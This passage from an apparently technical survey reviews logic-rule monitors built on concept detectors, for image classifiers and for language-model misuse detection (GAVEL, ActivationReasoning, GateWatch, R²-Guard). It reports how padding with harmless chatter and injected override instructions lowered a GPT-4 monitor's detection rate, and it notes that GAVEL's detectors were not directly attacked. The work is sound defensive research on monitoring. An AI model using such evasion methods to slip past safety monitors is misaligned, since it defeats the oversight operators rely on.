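These figures are far above the 0.62 to 0.70 of the body-part rule, but the tasks differ. Zimmermann and colleagues used a different detector, YOLOv8, and counted an image as unsafe if it missed even one person, however small. Crowded images therefore nearly always count as unsafe, so recognising a crowd probably helps the monitor. Their monitor also needs examples of the detector's failures and a second large network at run time, and its alarms come without a reason that a person could check.

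The body-part rule needs no examples of failures, so it may be fairer to compare it with three monitors in the same study that learned only what YOLOv8's activations look like on sound images. They scored between 0.525 and 0.543, hardly better than guessing. Because the set-ups differ so much, this is only a hint that a rule about bodies can detect misses that do not make the activations look unusual.

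In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested concept models of the kind the monitor uses by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They trained models for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. On crosswalks and highways, the overlap between predicted and true masks was 9.7% lower for street signs, 6.8% lower for cars and 2.3% lower for people than on arbitrary backgrounds. Some concept models apparently use an object's usual surroundings as evidence that the object is present. Training on images with random backgrounds reduced the problem with little extra effort, and even one new background per image helped. The experiments did not include body parts, so the effect on the arm rule is unknown, but a rule about street signs would rely on less accurate masks on the road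 than on average.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for images that make a network violate a rule. An ordinary adversarial attack changes an image very slightly until the network outputs the wrong class. Their version changes the image until a rule fails, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". To break this rule, the attack must remove "stop sign" from the output while keeping the readings for "red" and "octagonal" high. They prove that this extra condition can only shrink the set of outputs that count as a successful attack, and expect the resulting images to be especially useful for retraining.

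The position paper describes planned experiments but has no results yet. It also points out that, with any monitor of this kind, retraining the network can ruin the concept models attached to its layers, so engineers would have to freeze the early layers or retrain the concept models along with the network.

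## Detecting unfamiliar and tampered images with concept rules

The arm rule is used to find a detector's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Similar rules can flag images that a network should not classify because they are unlike its training data or have been tampered with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The car's classifier can only output the signs it was trained on, and it may output a wrong one with high confidence.

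### Rejecting images that break a rule

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, built a monitor called LogicOOD and tested it on German traffic signs. Three separate networks process each image. One predicts which of 43 signs it shows, another its colour and the third its shape. Traffic regulations supply one rule for each sign, such as

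class = stop sign → colour = red AND shape = octagon

LogicOOD rejects an image if the predicted class, colour and shape break a rule. Training the colour and shape networks required no extra labelling, because a sign's class determines its colour and shape.

The networks can produce 1,720 combinations of class, colour and shape, and only 43 of them satisfy the rules. If an unfamiliar image led to three random and unrelated predictions, it would have a 1 in 40 chance of passing. The real rate is much higher. Used alone, the rules reached an AUROC of 0.86. For a check with only two outcomes,

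AUROC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

so recall exceeded the false positive rate by 72 percentage points. The rules rejected well under 1% of genuine signs, which means that they caught a little over 72% of the unfamiliar images and let more than a quarter through.

The predictions are related because all three networks receive the same image. For example, the class network labelled one unfamiliar image "keep left" with 96% confidence. The other two predicted "blue" and "circle", which were reasonable descriptions of the image and also match a keep-left sign.

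LogicOOD therefore gives images that pass the rules a second score, which rises as the three networks become less confident. The baseline, called the ensemble, uses this score without the rules, so comparing it with LogicOOD shows how much the rules contribute. The table gives the FPR95, here the share of familiar images that a monitor rejects when it detects 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar images | Ensemble | LogicOOD | Best detector without rules |
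|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.99% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| Fruit | 8.58% | 7.33% | 0.06% |
| Primates | 14.12% | 15.46% | 1.74% |

The rules clearly helped on traffic signs. On fruit, where they give the expected colour of each of 33 types, the improvement was small and within the variation between training runs. On primates, they made the result worse. ViM, a detector that uses activations but no rules, did far better than LogicOOD on both fruit and primates.

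The primate rules come from WordNet. Under these rules, a gibbon is a lesser ape, a lesser ape is an ape, and an ape is not a monkey. Eight predictions have to agree, so one wrong prediction can cause the rules to reject a primate image. The class network had misclassified 46.8% of the primate images that the rules rejected, compared with 18.6% of all primate images. Many of these rejections therefore pointed to classification mistakes, but a test of OOD detection counts them as false alarms.

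Unlike ViM, LogicOOD can give a reason for rejecting an image. In one case, the class network labelled an image that was not a sign as "priority road" with 100% confidence. The colour network predicted "red", but priority road signs are yellow, so an engineer can see why the monitor rejected the image.

Kirchheim and colleagues also prove that adding a rule never makes the monitor accept an image it previously rejected. Adding rules therefore makes the monitor more cautious, but it may eventually reject too many genuine images to be usable.

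### Giving each rule a weight

Strict rules suit traffic signs, because the law fixes their colours, but they suit faces less well, because a rule such as "people with grey hair are not young" has exceptions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) replaces the strict check with weighted rules. In a Markov logic network, the probability of a combination of concepts is proportional to e^s, where s is the sum of the weights of the rules that the combination satisfies. Training sets the weights to make the combinations in familiar images as probable as possible.

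The monitor needs only s, and combines it with an existing OOD detector:

outlier score = −s × ordinariness

An image's ordinariness is the share of familiar images that the existing detector rates as at least as unusual as that image. It is close to 1 for a very typical image and close to 0 for one more unusual than almost all familiar images. A higher outlier score makes the image more suspicious. When s is positive, as it usually is, a higher score is one closer to 0.

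Suppose a monitor has three rules. The stop-sign rule has the weight that Kirchheim and Ortmeier report, about 4.89. The other two rules, with invented weights, are "a priority road sign is yellow and square" (3.00) and "a keep-right sign is blue and round" (2.11). The monitor raises an alarm if the outlier score is above −0.3.

| Image that the class network labels "stop sign" | s | Ordinariness | Outlier score | Alarm |
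|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon, typical | 10.00 | 0.50 | −5.00 | no |
| Red octagon, rather unusual | 10.00 | 0.04 | −0.40 | no |
| Red circle, rather unusual | 5.11 | 0.04 | −0.20 | yes |
| Red circle, typical | 5.11 | 0.50 | −2.56 | no |

The rules for priority road and keep-right signs count as satisfied in every row, because their "if" parts are false. Breaking the stop-sign rule leaves s at 5.11, about half its full value, so the monitor raises an alarm at an ordinariness of up to about 0.06 instead of 0.03. Because the two numbers are multiplied, a broken rule is not enough to raise an alarm if the image looks typical to the existing detector, as the last row shows. LogicOOD would reject the same image. With all 43 rules, s could be much larger, and losing 4.89 would then reduce the score by a smaller proportion.

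The next table compares the two kinds of rules on traffic signs and faces. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses no rules, measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for each class, relative to the normal spread.

| Detector | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Faces: AUROC | Faces: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.86 | 94% | 0.51 | 92% |
| Weighted rules | 0.86 | 94% | 0.84 | 42% |
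| Ensemble | 0.998 | 0.86% | 0.83 | 43% |
| Strict rules and ensemble | 0.999 | 0.48% | 0.54 | 77% |
| Weighted rules and ensemble | 0.999 | 0.54% | 0.90 | 25% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.992 | 1.85% | 0.95 | 18% |
| Weighted rules and Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 1.20% | 0.96 | 14% |

On signs, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.86 but an FPR95 of 94%, because the rules cannot rank the images that pass them. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the monitor usually has to lower its threshold so far that it also rejects every genuine sign.

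Adding weighted rules to the ensemble cut the FPR95 from 0.86% to 0.54%, or from 86 to 54 false alarms per 10,000 genuine signs. Strict rules reached 0.48%, a difference within the margin of error. Weights can make little difference here because each image gets one class and can break only the rule for that class. The gain from adding rules disappeared when the concept networks shared a backbone instead of being separate.

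These results provide little evidence about how the method handles foreign or altered signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier motivate it with the example of a blue stop sign, which most people would find odd, but the unfamiliar images they list are random noise and photographs of rooms, places, plants and animals. A foreign sign with the same colour and shape as a German one could satisfy every rule.

### Rules mined from faces

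For faces, nobody had a list of rules to start from. Kirchheim and Ortmeier used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs with labels for attributes such as "young" and "wearing lipstick", and let an algorithm search for rules. It tried 702 candidates one after another and kept a rule only if adding it raised the AUROC on validation images by at least 0.01. Photographs of textures served as the unfamiliar images. Five rules survived:

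- Every face is young.
- Heavy makeup implies grey hair.
- Lipstick implies grey hair.
- Lipstick implies no beard.
- A face that is not male has no beard.

The second and third are plainly not domain knowledge. They are still usable, because training can give them a low or negative weight. A simplified case with a single rule, "if A then B", shows how this happens. Two yes/no attributes have four combinations, and three of these satisfy the rule. If the rule holds for a share q of the familiar images, the weight that fits them best is

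w = ln( q / (3(1 − q)) )

A rule that holds for 99% of faces gets a weight of 3.5, so breaking it raises a face's outlier score a lot. If "heavy makeup implies grey hair" held for only 60% of faces, its weight would be −0.69, and breaking it would lower the score. A face with heavy makeup and brown hair would then count as slightly more normal. Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained the weights of all five rules together, so the real values will differ, but they note that weights can be negative.

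Strict logic cannot correct for this. It rejects every older face and everyone who wears heavy makeup without having grey hair, which explains why its AUROC is close to chance and why adding it made the ensemble so much worse. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to strict logic, because the search selected rules that worked well with weights. A few handwritten strict rules might have done better.

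Weighted rules raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90, but raised the Mahalanobis detector's only from 0.95 to 0.96. The rules seem to help most when the detector is weak. Several detectors that scored below 0.5 on faces rose to between 0.7 and 0.75 with the rules.

Mined rules also depend on which unfamiliar images the search uses. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier searched with random noise, the resulting rules made the Mahalanobis detector worse, but rules from most other image collections improved it. Without the minimum gain of 0.01, the search kept 40 rules and overfitted.

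Concept rules can also discriminate. If "every face is young" has a positive weight, the monitor treats older people as more suspicious. Kirchheim and Ortmeier acknowledge that mined rules can embed bias against underrepresented groups. They argue that engineers can at least read such a rule and change its weight, which they cannot do with a bias hidden among a network's parameters.

### Comparing an image's concepts with stored patterns

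Tampering can be harder to notice than unfamiliar content, because an adversarial attack may change an image too slightly for people to see. Hu and colleagues looked for signs of such attacks in ResNet18, the ten-class image classifier whose embeddings they interpreted by mapping them to CLIP. For each image, they compared 18 concepts pairwise, which gave a grid of 324 statements such as "wheels > ears". These statements all follow from one ranking of the 18 concepts, so they carry less information than 324 independent comparisons would.

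They first traced errors by ResNet18 to either its encoder, which computes the embedding, or its final layer, which turns the embedding into a class. When CLIP classified a photograph correctly but ResNet18 did not, they gave ResNet18's mapped embedding to CLIP's classifier. A wrong answer pointed to the encoder, as in the earlier example of a plane classified as a ship, and a right answer pointed to the final layer. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly. Of these 145 errors, they attributed 61 to the encoder and 84 to the final layer.

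To check this procedure, they damaged ResNet18 by randomizing some of its weights. The procedure attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder when the damage was spread through the encoder, and 98% to the final layer when the damage was there. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the final layer, so the split between 61 and 84 is uncertain.

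Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks an image in many small steps, each making the correct class less likely. Hu and colleagues limited the change at each pixel to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. ResNet18 then misclassified every test image, and the procedure placed 93% of the errors in the encoder, a very different share from that without the attack.

This is a problem for rules such as "if the output is 'truck', wheels > ears". An error in the final layer can leave the concept readings intact, so they may contradict the wrong output, but an error in the encoder changes the readings too. Among attacked images that ResNet18 wrongly labelled "truck", most of the comparisons expected of a truck held, so a monitor with only those rules would have missed many of the attacks. Comparisons unrelated to trucks looked less regular.

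Hu and colleagues therefore used the whole grid and compared it with stored patterns:

1. For each class, collect untampered images that ResNet18 classified correctly and attacked images that it wrongly put in that class.
2. For each of the two groups, store the statements that are true of at least 60% of its images.
3. For a new image, measure the overlap between its true statements and each stored pattern, as the number of statements in both divided by the number in either.
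4. Raise an alarm if the overlap with the attack pattern is larger.

Suppose statements A, B and C are true of a new image. The clean pattern for its class contains A, B and D, and the attack pattern contains B and C. The image overlaps more with the attack pattern (2/3) than with the clean pattern (2/4), so the monitor raises an alarm. People choose the concepts, but the patterns come from examples, so this monitor has no written rules to check.

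| Attack | Attacked images caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 68% | 21% |
| FAB | 68% | 5% |
| FGSM | 74% | 6% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63% | 15% |
| PGD, limit on the total change | 10% | 8% |

FAB and FGSM are two other standard attacks. In the last row, the monitor was hardly better than chance, but ResNet18 still classified 96% of those images correctly, so there was little to catch. In the other rows, the monitor was clearly better than chance. Those results probably overstate how well it would detect a new kind of attack, because the stored patterns came from the same attacks as the test images, and the 60% cut-off was the one that gave the best detection accuracy.

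The same method can check for ordinary misclassifications by using a stored pattern of past mistakes instead of the attack pattern. The published figures for this use are inconsistent. The monitor caught between 50% and 100% of the mistakes in each of the ten classes, but the reported total is 16%, and the total cannot be lower than the lowest rate for any class. Neither figure matches the introduction, which gives a detection accuracy of "approx. 80%" for both attacks and misclassifications.

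Hu and colleagues attribute the low total to the small number of mistakes available for building the patterns, but this does not resolve the contradiction. The class figures are also imprecise. A quarter of the 163 misclassified images were left for testing, or about four per class, so one image changes a class's figure by roughly 25 percentage points.

A monitor with either set of figures would be poorly suited to ordinary errors, because most of its alarms would be false. The total has a false positive rate of 5%, and ResNet18 misclassifies only about 3% of ordinary images, so about one alarm in ten would be correct. The class figures average a 74% detection rate and a 28% false positive rate, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

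Running CLIP itself alongside ResNet18 would be a simpler check, since CLIP classified 98.8% of the test images correctly and ResNet18 classified 96.7%. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow for that, while their monitor needs only the stored patterns and the map at run time.

### Attacks that produce impossible combinations

Written rules can detect more when a classifier outputs several labels that must be consistent with each other. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four labels and four rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, a vehicle is not an animal, and every image has at least one of the four labels. An attack that adds the label "cat" to a picture of a motorbike breaks a rule unless it also adds "animal" and removes both "motorbike" and "vehicle".

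The fourth rule guards against attacks that suppress every label. Such attacks could satisfy the other three rules, which all have the form "if … then". Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to rules that require some label to be present.

Melacci and colleagues' monitor calculates each rule violation in product logic and rejects an image if the weighted sum of the violations exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejects about 10% of untampered validation images. They also penalized the same violations when training some of the classifiers.

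Melacci and colleagues tested the monitor on three image collections, with rules such as "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird". The attacker had no access to the classifier or the rules and prepared the tampered images using a substitute network. The monitor clearly improved results on all three collections when rejecting an attack was counted as a success. On average it performed about as well as Neural Rejection, a defence that uses no rules and rejects images whose internal representation is far from those of the training examples.

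How well the rules detected attacks depended on the type of rule. In CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 specific classes and 20 broader ones, the rules mostly link each specific class to its broader one. Attacks often raised the scores for both labels together, so the false labels were consistent with each other and broke fewer rules.

Melacci and colleagues also tested faulty rule sets on the animal images. Even the smallest set they tried, which had no rules about mammals or birds, made the classifier more robust. Changing four rules or adding four false ones reduced the benefit but did not remove it, because the correct rules still contributed to the sum. Loosening the rules' conclusions, for example by replacing "zebra" with "zebra or tiger", did the most harm. The monitor helped much less against an attacker who knew the rules, because such an attacker can look for image changes that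 respect them.

The clearest separation between attacks and ordinary data is found outside image recognition. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied network traffic records and features of phishing websites, where some combinations of values cannot occur. For example, a UDP connection has no TCP flags, because TCP is a different protocol. A monitor can also read the protocol directly from the record, so it doesn't need a concept detector that an attack could fool.

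An algorithm learned the rules from the data by starting with every possible rule of a simple form and deleting each one that any real record violated. This left 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing sites. One of the remaining rules, which experts would expect, is that a connection carries no data if the other side refuses it.

Up to 82% of the records that the PGD attack produced broke at least one learned rule. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from training records alone, only 1.7% of new, real traffic records and 0.45% of new, real phishing records broke any. How often altered records break a rule depends heavily on the attack. After ten steps, nearly 60% of the records from PGD, which changes many features at once, broke a rule, compared with at most 10% for an attack that changed one feature at a time.

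## Logical rules over the activations of language models

Unlike a network traffic record, which has a field for its protocol, a conversation has no field that marks a threat or a request for payment details, so rules about a language model's behaviour depend on concept detectors. GAVEL, a monitor by Rozenfeld and colleagues, is a detailed example of how to build rules from the detectors' outputs.

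### From example texts to rules

GAVEL has 23 concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements. Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "download". Three are tasks, such as "create content", six are behaviours, such as "threaten" or "masquerade as human", and seven are topics, such as "taxation" or "personal information". Building and running the monitor takes six steps:

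1. Write example texts. GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, and 300 per element went into training. One for "threaten" is "You will regret this unless you pay me".
2. Prompt the language model with the element. The prompt is "Think about [element] while revising the following", and one of the example texts follows it. Detection was less accurate when the model simply read the texts, or revised them without the element's name in the prompt.
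3. Collect activations for each token the model generates in reply. GAVEL uses the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In Mistral-7B, it joins the outputs of layers 13 to 26 into one long vector.
4. Train a classifier on these vectors. It is a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It takes five tokens at a time and outputs a probability for each of the 23 elements.
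5. Keep a record during the conversation. An element goes on the record when its probability exceeds a threshold. In most of the experiments it then stayed there until the conversation ended.
6. Evaluate the rules on the record.

The monitor caught 95.5% of misuse on average when step 3 used attention outputs, compared with 82.3% when it used activations from the feedforward layers, the other main component of the model. It also raised fewer false alarms with attention outputs.

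Each training text illustrates only one element, but real conversations combine them. The classifier could still detect several elements at once, and did so on at least one token in 54% of the dialogues that Rozenfeld and colleagues analysed.

The examples and rules are plain text, so developers can reuse them for another language model and need to retrain only the classifier. Rozenfeld and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma model. English examples also worked for other languages. In Spanish and Mandarin, the monitor caught 86% to 98% of the dialogues for four types of misuse, with false positive rates of at most 2%.

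Five of the nine published rules are:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide something OR personal information) |
| SQL injection | write a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Racist content | create content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation |

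The rule for racist content shows why Rozenfeld and colleagues split misuse into elements. A question about the history of an ethnic group triggers the detector for the topic but not the one for hate speech, so the rule stays false. The election rule, however, matches neutral voting guides as well as propaganda, so it suits an operator who wants to ban all election content but not one who wants to ban only propaganda.

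### The phishing rule in a conversation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a message to a bank's customers. The conversation is invented.

| What the model does | Elements detected | Elements on record | Phishing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how banks announce new card terms | none | none | false |
| Drafts a notice about new opening hours | create content | create content | false |
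| Adds a link and tells readers to open it within 24 hours | create content, click | create content, click | true |

The rule becomes true in the last row, and the monitor makes the chatbot refuse.

Suppose that, after the notice about opening hours, the person asks how to install a printer and the model tells them to click "Add device". The record now contains both "create content" and "click", so the rule becomes true, although the notice contained no link and the printer instructions are harmless. The rule requires both elements to occur in the conversation, but not in the same text.

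A single reply can also match by accident. The definition of the topic "personal information" covers any sensitive personal data, so a request for a CV with a home address and phone number could trigger both "create content" and "personal information".

### Test results

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the five types of misuse in the table of rules and four others: anti-LGBTQ content, conversations that reinforce delusions, romance scams and online-shopping scams. For each of the nine types, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless dialogues on similar subjects. The researchers used 50 of the 150 misuse dialogues to set the thresholds. The dialogues had 7 to 18 exchanges, because some misuse emerges only gradually.

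The closest comparison is a classifier that also reads Mistral-7B's attention outputs but predicts the type of misuse without using elements or rules. The table also includes two collections of ordinary conversations, UltraChat and DialogSum.

| | GAVEL | Direct misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Mean balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate on similar harmless dialogues | 0.4% | 7% |
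| False positive rate on UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| False positive rate on DialogSum | 0.8% | 0% |

Rozenfeld and colleagues needed a graded score for each rule to compute an AUROC, so they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rule's required elements. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while 0.9 and 0.01 give 0.09, so one missing element makes the score low. Taking the root keeps rules with many elements comparable to rules with few.

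On the dialogues written for the test, GAVEL outperforms the direct classifier mainly by raising fewer false alarms. The direct classifier was trained on 1,000 misuse dialogues per type and no harmless ones, so it could pick up anything those dialogues had in common, including their subject. It flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues related to phishing, which accounts for more than half of its average false positive rate. GAVEL was also trained without harmless dialogues, but it had separate examples for topics and behaviours.

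The monitor is also cheap to run. It added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B needed per token, or less than 1%.

GAVEL may perform less well in use than in this test, for two reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote both the example texts and the test dialogues, so they probably have a similar style. The dialogues also already existed, so Mistral-7B presumably read them rather than generating them. The scores therefore show that GAVEL recognizes misuse in text a model reads, but are weaker evidence that it would recognize misuse while the model generates text.

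### False alarms on ordinary conversations

GAVEL flagged 8.8% of UltraChat conversations, almost three times as many as the direct classifier. That is a high rate for a chatbot. If 10 in 10,000 conversations were misuse and GAVEL caught all 10, it would also flag about 880 harmless ones, so only about one in 90 flagged conversations would be misuse.

The record could cause many of these alarms. GAVEL allows NOT, but all nine rules use only AND and OR. Adding an element to the record can therefore make a rule true but never false, so the chance of a match can only grow as a conversation continues.

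A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly mistakes add up. Suppose that, in each five-token segment, the classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly detecting a given element. After 1,000 tokens, or 200 segments, the chance that the element is wrongly on the record is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If errors are independent, a rule that requires two such elements has about a 3% chance of being true by mistake. After 2,000 tokens, the chance of error is 33% for each element and 11% for the rule, so doubling the length more than triples this rule's false alarms.

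Correct detections can combine in the same way, as in the printer example. UltraChat contains many requests to write something, which add "create content" to the record. The phishing and election rules then need only one more detected instruction or topic in order to match. DialogSum consists of everyday dialogues between people, where such requests are presumably rare, and its rate was 0.8%.

The harmless dialogues written for the test were also long, so length alone cannot explain why their results differ from those for ordinary conversations. Each written dialogue stayed close to one subject and may have been checked only against the rule for its own type of misuse, whereas an ordinary conversation can match any of the nine rules. Results for the written dialogues also vary between experiments. For online-shopping scams, the false positive rate was 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison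 with GPT-4 and 14% in the experiment on attention outputs.

A shorter record would reduce accidental matches, but it could miss a romance scam in which the model builds trust early and asks for money much later. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention shortening the record but leave it to future work to find better ways of limiting it.

The full record may also help against attempts to hide misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which read the conversations as text and was told what to look for. Both caught about 94% of misuse in normal dialogues. When the attacker mixed harmful content with a lot of harmless chatter, GAVEL still caught 94% on average, but GPT-4 caught 23%. When the text contained instructions meant to override the monitor's own, GAVEL again caught 94% and GPT-4 caught 56%.

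GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model that reads the same text might do much better. The comparison under adversarial attacks also reports only the share of misuse caught, so it does not show whether GAVEL's robustness comes with more false alarms. Testing harmless conversations padded with chatter would show this. None of the attacks targeted GAVEL's detectors directly, for example by looking for wording that produces a threat without triggering the "threaten" detector.

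### Tests for misuse, not for consistency

All nine rules are signature rules, so a match means that a conversation resembles a known kind of misuse. None of them can show that two readings contradict each other, which would require a constraint such as "if the model tells the user that it is an AI system, it is not masquerading as a human". If the classifier detected both in the same reply, either one detection would be wrong or the model would be behaving inconsistently. GAVEL would need an extra element for this constraint, but its rule language could already express it.

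GAVEL was also tested on 250 dialogues in which a model secretly promotes a medical service while posing as an unbiased adviser. It flagged 73% of them, while GPT-4 flagged 24%. GAVEL's rule requires a healthcare topic, either "being deceptive" or "promoting", and either "build trust" or "role playing". The rule can raise an alarm without detecting "being deceptive", so the result does not show that GAVEL detected deceptive intent.

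### Deriving concepts that no detector covers

In GAVEL, every concept in a rule needs its own detector. ActivationReasoning, by Helff and colleagues, can also derive new concepts from those it detects. It builds its detectors from SAE features and treats each concept as a proposition that is true if the concept's score exceeds its threshold. It then uses forward chaining, applying every rule whose "if" part is true, adding the conclusions to the list of true propositions, and repeating this until a round adds nothing.

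Their main example is a sentence about a failed selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, USA. Suppose the system has detectors for "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" but none for the Golden Gate Bridge. The scores and the second rule below are invented.

| Concept | Score | Threshold | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 2.1 | 1.2 | true |
| San Francisco | 1.8 | 1.0 | true |
| USA | 1.5 | 0.9 | true |

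The rules are

bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge

Golden Gate Bridge → landmark

In the first round, the "if" part of the first rule is true, so the system adds "Golden Gate Bridge". The second rule then applies, so the next round adds "landmark". The third round adds nothing, so the process stops.

The derived concept is only as reliable as the rule. San Francisco also has the Bay Bridge, and a sentence about it could make the same three propositions true. The system would then derive "Golden Gate Bridge", and forward chaining has no step that checks this conclusion against other evidence.

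Helff and colleagues average the scores over the whole text for concepts that do not belong to any particular word. In their example, the sentence ends with an ironic remark that the selfie "went well", and "sarcasm" becomes true only after this averaging.

The system can also use its conclusions to influence what the model writes, by adding a vector for the concluded concept to the model's activations. Helff and colleagues used this method to get answers to test questions.

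### What the reasoning scores measure

PrOntoQA is a test of deduction about made-up categories, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows. One problem states that Alex is a lempus and asks whether Alex is not fast. Among about twenty other statements are these:

lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast

The answer is "true" and takes five steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 50%.

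| System | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions, reasoning step by step, with a vote over four samples | 92.4 | 83.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 74.4 | 66.4 |
| ActivationReasoning on Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

The systems did different tasks, so the rise from about 51% to 95% does not by itself show a large improvement in reasoning. The language models received the statements as text and had to find the chain themselves. In ActivationReasoning, a solver received the same statements as ready-made rules and did the forward chaining. Llama only supplied readable concepts from the question and was steered to the answer.

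The score doesn't fall as the number of steps grows because a solver makes no more mistakes in five steps than in one. On Gemma-2-9B, the score was 93.5% at all three lengths, so the remaining errors probably came from reading the question or steering the answer. When Helff and colleagues gave the instruction-trained Llama the same structured rules as text, it scored between 48% and 51%, because it still had to do the deduction itself.

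The results therefore show that a program can read concepts from activations accurately enough to combine them by logic, but not that Llama reasons in this way. To check a model's own reasoning, a monitor would have to find the intermediate conclusions, such as "Alex is an impus", in the activations, whereas here the solver adds them.

A second test, Rail2Country, helps to separate errors in detecting concepts from errors in steering the model's answer. Each text describes a train whose cars have the colours of a national flag, and the model must name the country. When the descriptions named the colours, ActivationReasoning detected every colour correctly with both Gemma and Llama. It named the right country in 93.7% of cases with Gemma but only 74.7% with Llama. Since the detected colours and the rules were correct, most of Llama's errors must have arisen later, probably when the system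 tried to steer the answer.

Harder descriptions replaced colours with comparisons, such as "like a tomato" for red. The single SAE feature that best matched each colour failed on all of them, while the combined features of ActivationReasoning recognized 93% on Llama and 91% on Gemma. Performance varied between phrases, and on Gemma "like a banana" was recognized as yellow in only 12% of cases. A monitor with a rule about "yellow" would be unreliable for such text even if the rule were correct.

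Plain AND cannot express order. The printed rules for this test define France as "blue AND white AND red" and the Netherlands as "red AND white AND blue". These are logically the same condition, so the system must also use the order of the detections. GAVEL's record doesn't store order, so its rules cannot distinguish a threat followed by a question about taxes from a tax demand followed by a threat.

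The safety test of ActivationReasoning used even less logic. It applied 14 rules of the form "terrorism → unsafe" to BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless texts. The rules were the same for every type of detector, so better detectors accounted for the rise in balanced accuracy from 57.9% with the most active SAE feature to 83.0% with decision trees. Misinformation reached only 62.0% even with the trees, and a rule cannot compensate for a detector that barely picks up its concept.

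False alarms also accumulate when many rules have the same conclusion. If 14 independent detectors each flagged 5% of harmless texts, about half of harmless texts would trigger at least one detector and count as unsafe.

### Rules found by an algorithm

Spanioli and David's algorithm builds a rule for GateWatch by picking the SAE features whose presence differs most between two classes of labelled texts, then searching for a short rule that combines them. The rules averaged 80.5% accuracy on 24 classification tasks, compared with 81.7% for a probe on all 16,384 SAE features of one layer and 83.8% for the best probes on raw activations.

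The short logical form itself barely reduced accuracy. Standard classifiers given the same few features scored between 80.4% and 80.6%. Limiting the rules to one layer and the last token reduced their accuracy much more, to 74.0%.

GateWatch also offers alternatives to GAVEL's record. It can count a feature if it is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. The search selected "anywhere" for 47% of the features and "at least twice" for 14%. Requiring a second detection would filter out some of the isolated mistakes that accumulate in GAVEL's record, though nobody appears to have tried this in GAVEL.

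The rules beat the full SAE probe by 2.6 percentage points on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts occur in a text, such as detecting spam or sentiment, but trailed it by 5.6 points on 11 tasks that depend on relations between statements, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Rules about which concepts are present capture little of how those concepts relate, and this would also weaken rules about who threatens whom or whether an answer contradicts an earlier one.

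A rule can also be readable without containing any recognizable knowledge. One rule from an earlier run classified sentences by whether they answer a question. Its features had descriptions such as "intellectual property", "crisis and emergency terminology" and "social awareness or activism". Nobody would write such a rule from an understanding of the task, and an engineer could not tell whether a match was plausible. Spanioli and David tested the rules only on fixed collections of texts, so their performance in live monitoring is unknown.

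### Guardrails that read text or actions

A guardrail is a separate system that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model. Some guardrails combine learned detectors with logical rules but have no access to activations. For example, *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) adds two kinds of rule to existing classifiers that read a text and give probabilities for categories such as "self-harm" and "sexual content". Direct rules, such as "self-harm → unsafe", define what the guardrail should flag. Indirect rules, such as "instructions for self-harm → self-harm", relate categories to each other.

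The indirect rules are constraints of the same kind as "an arm belongs to a person". If the classifiers give a text a high probability of containing instructions for self-harm but a low probability of concerning self-harm, at least one of these probabilities is wrong. R²-Guard then uses a Markov logic network to adjust the probabilities instead of raising an alarm. For each combination of categories, it multiplies the classifiers' probabilities together and then by eˢ, where s is again the total weight of the rules the combination satisfies. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

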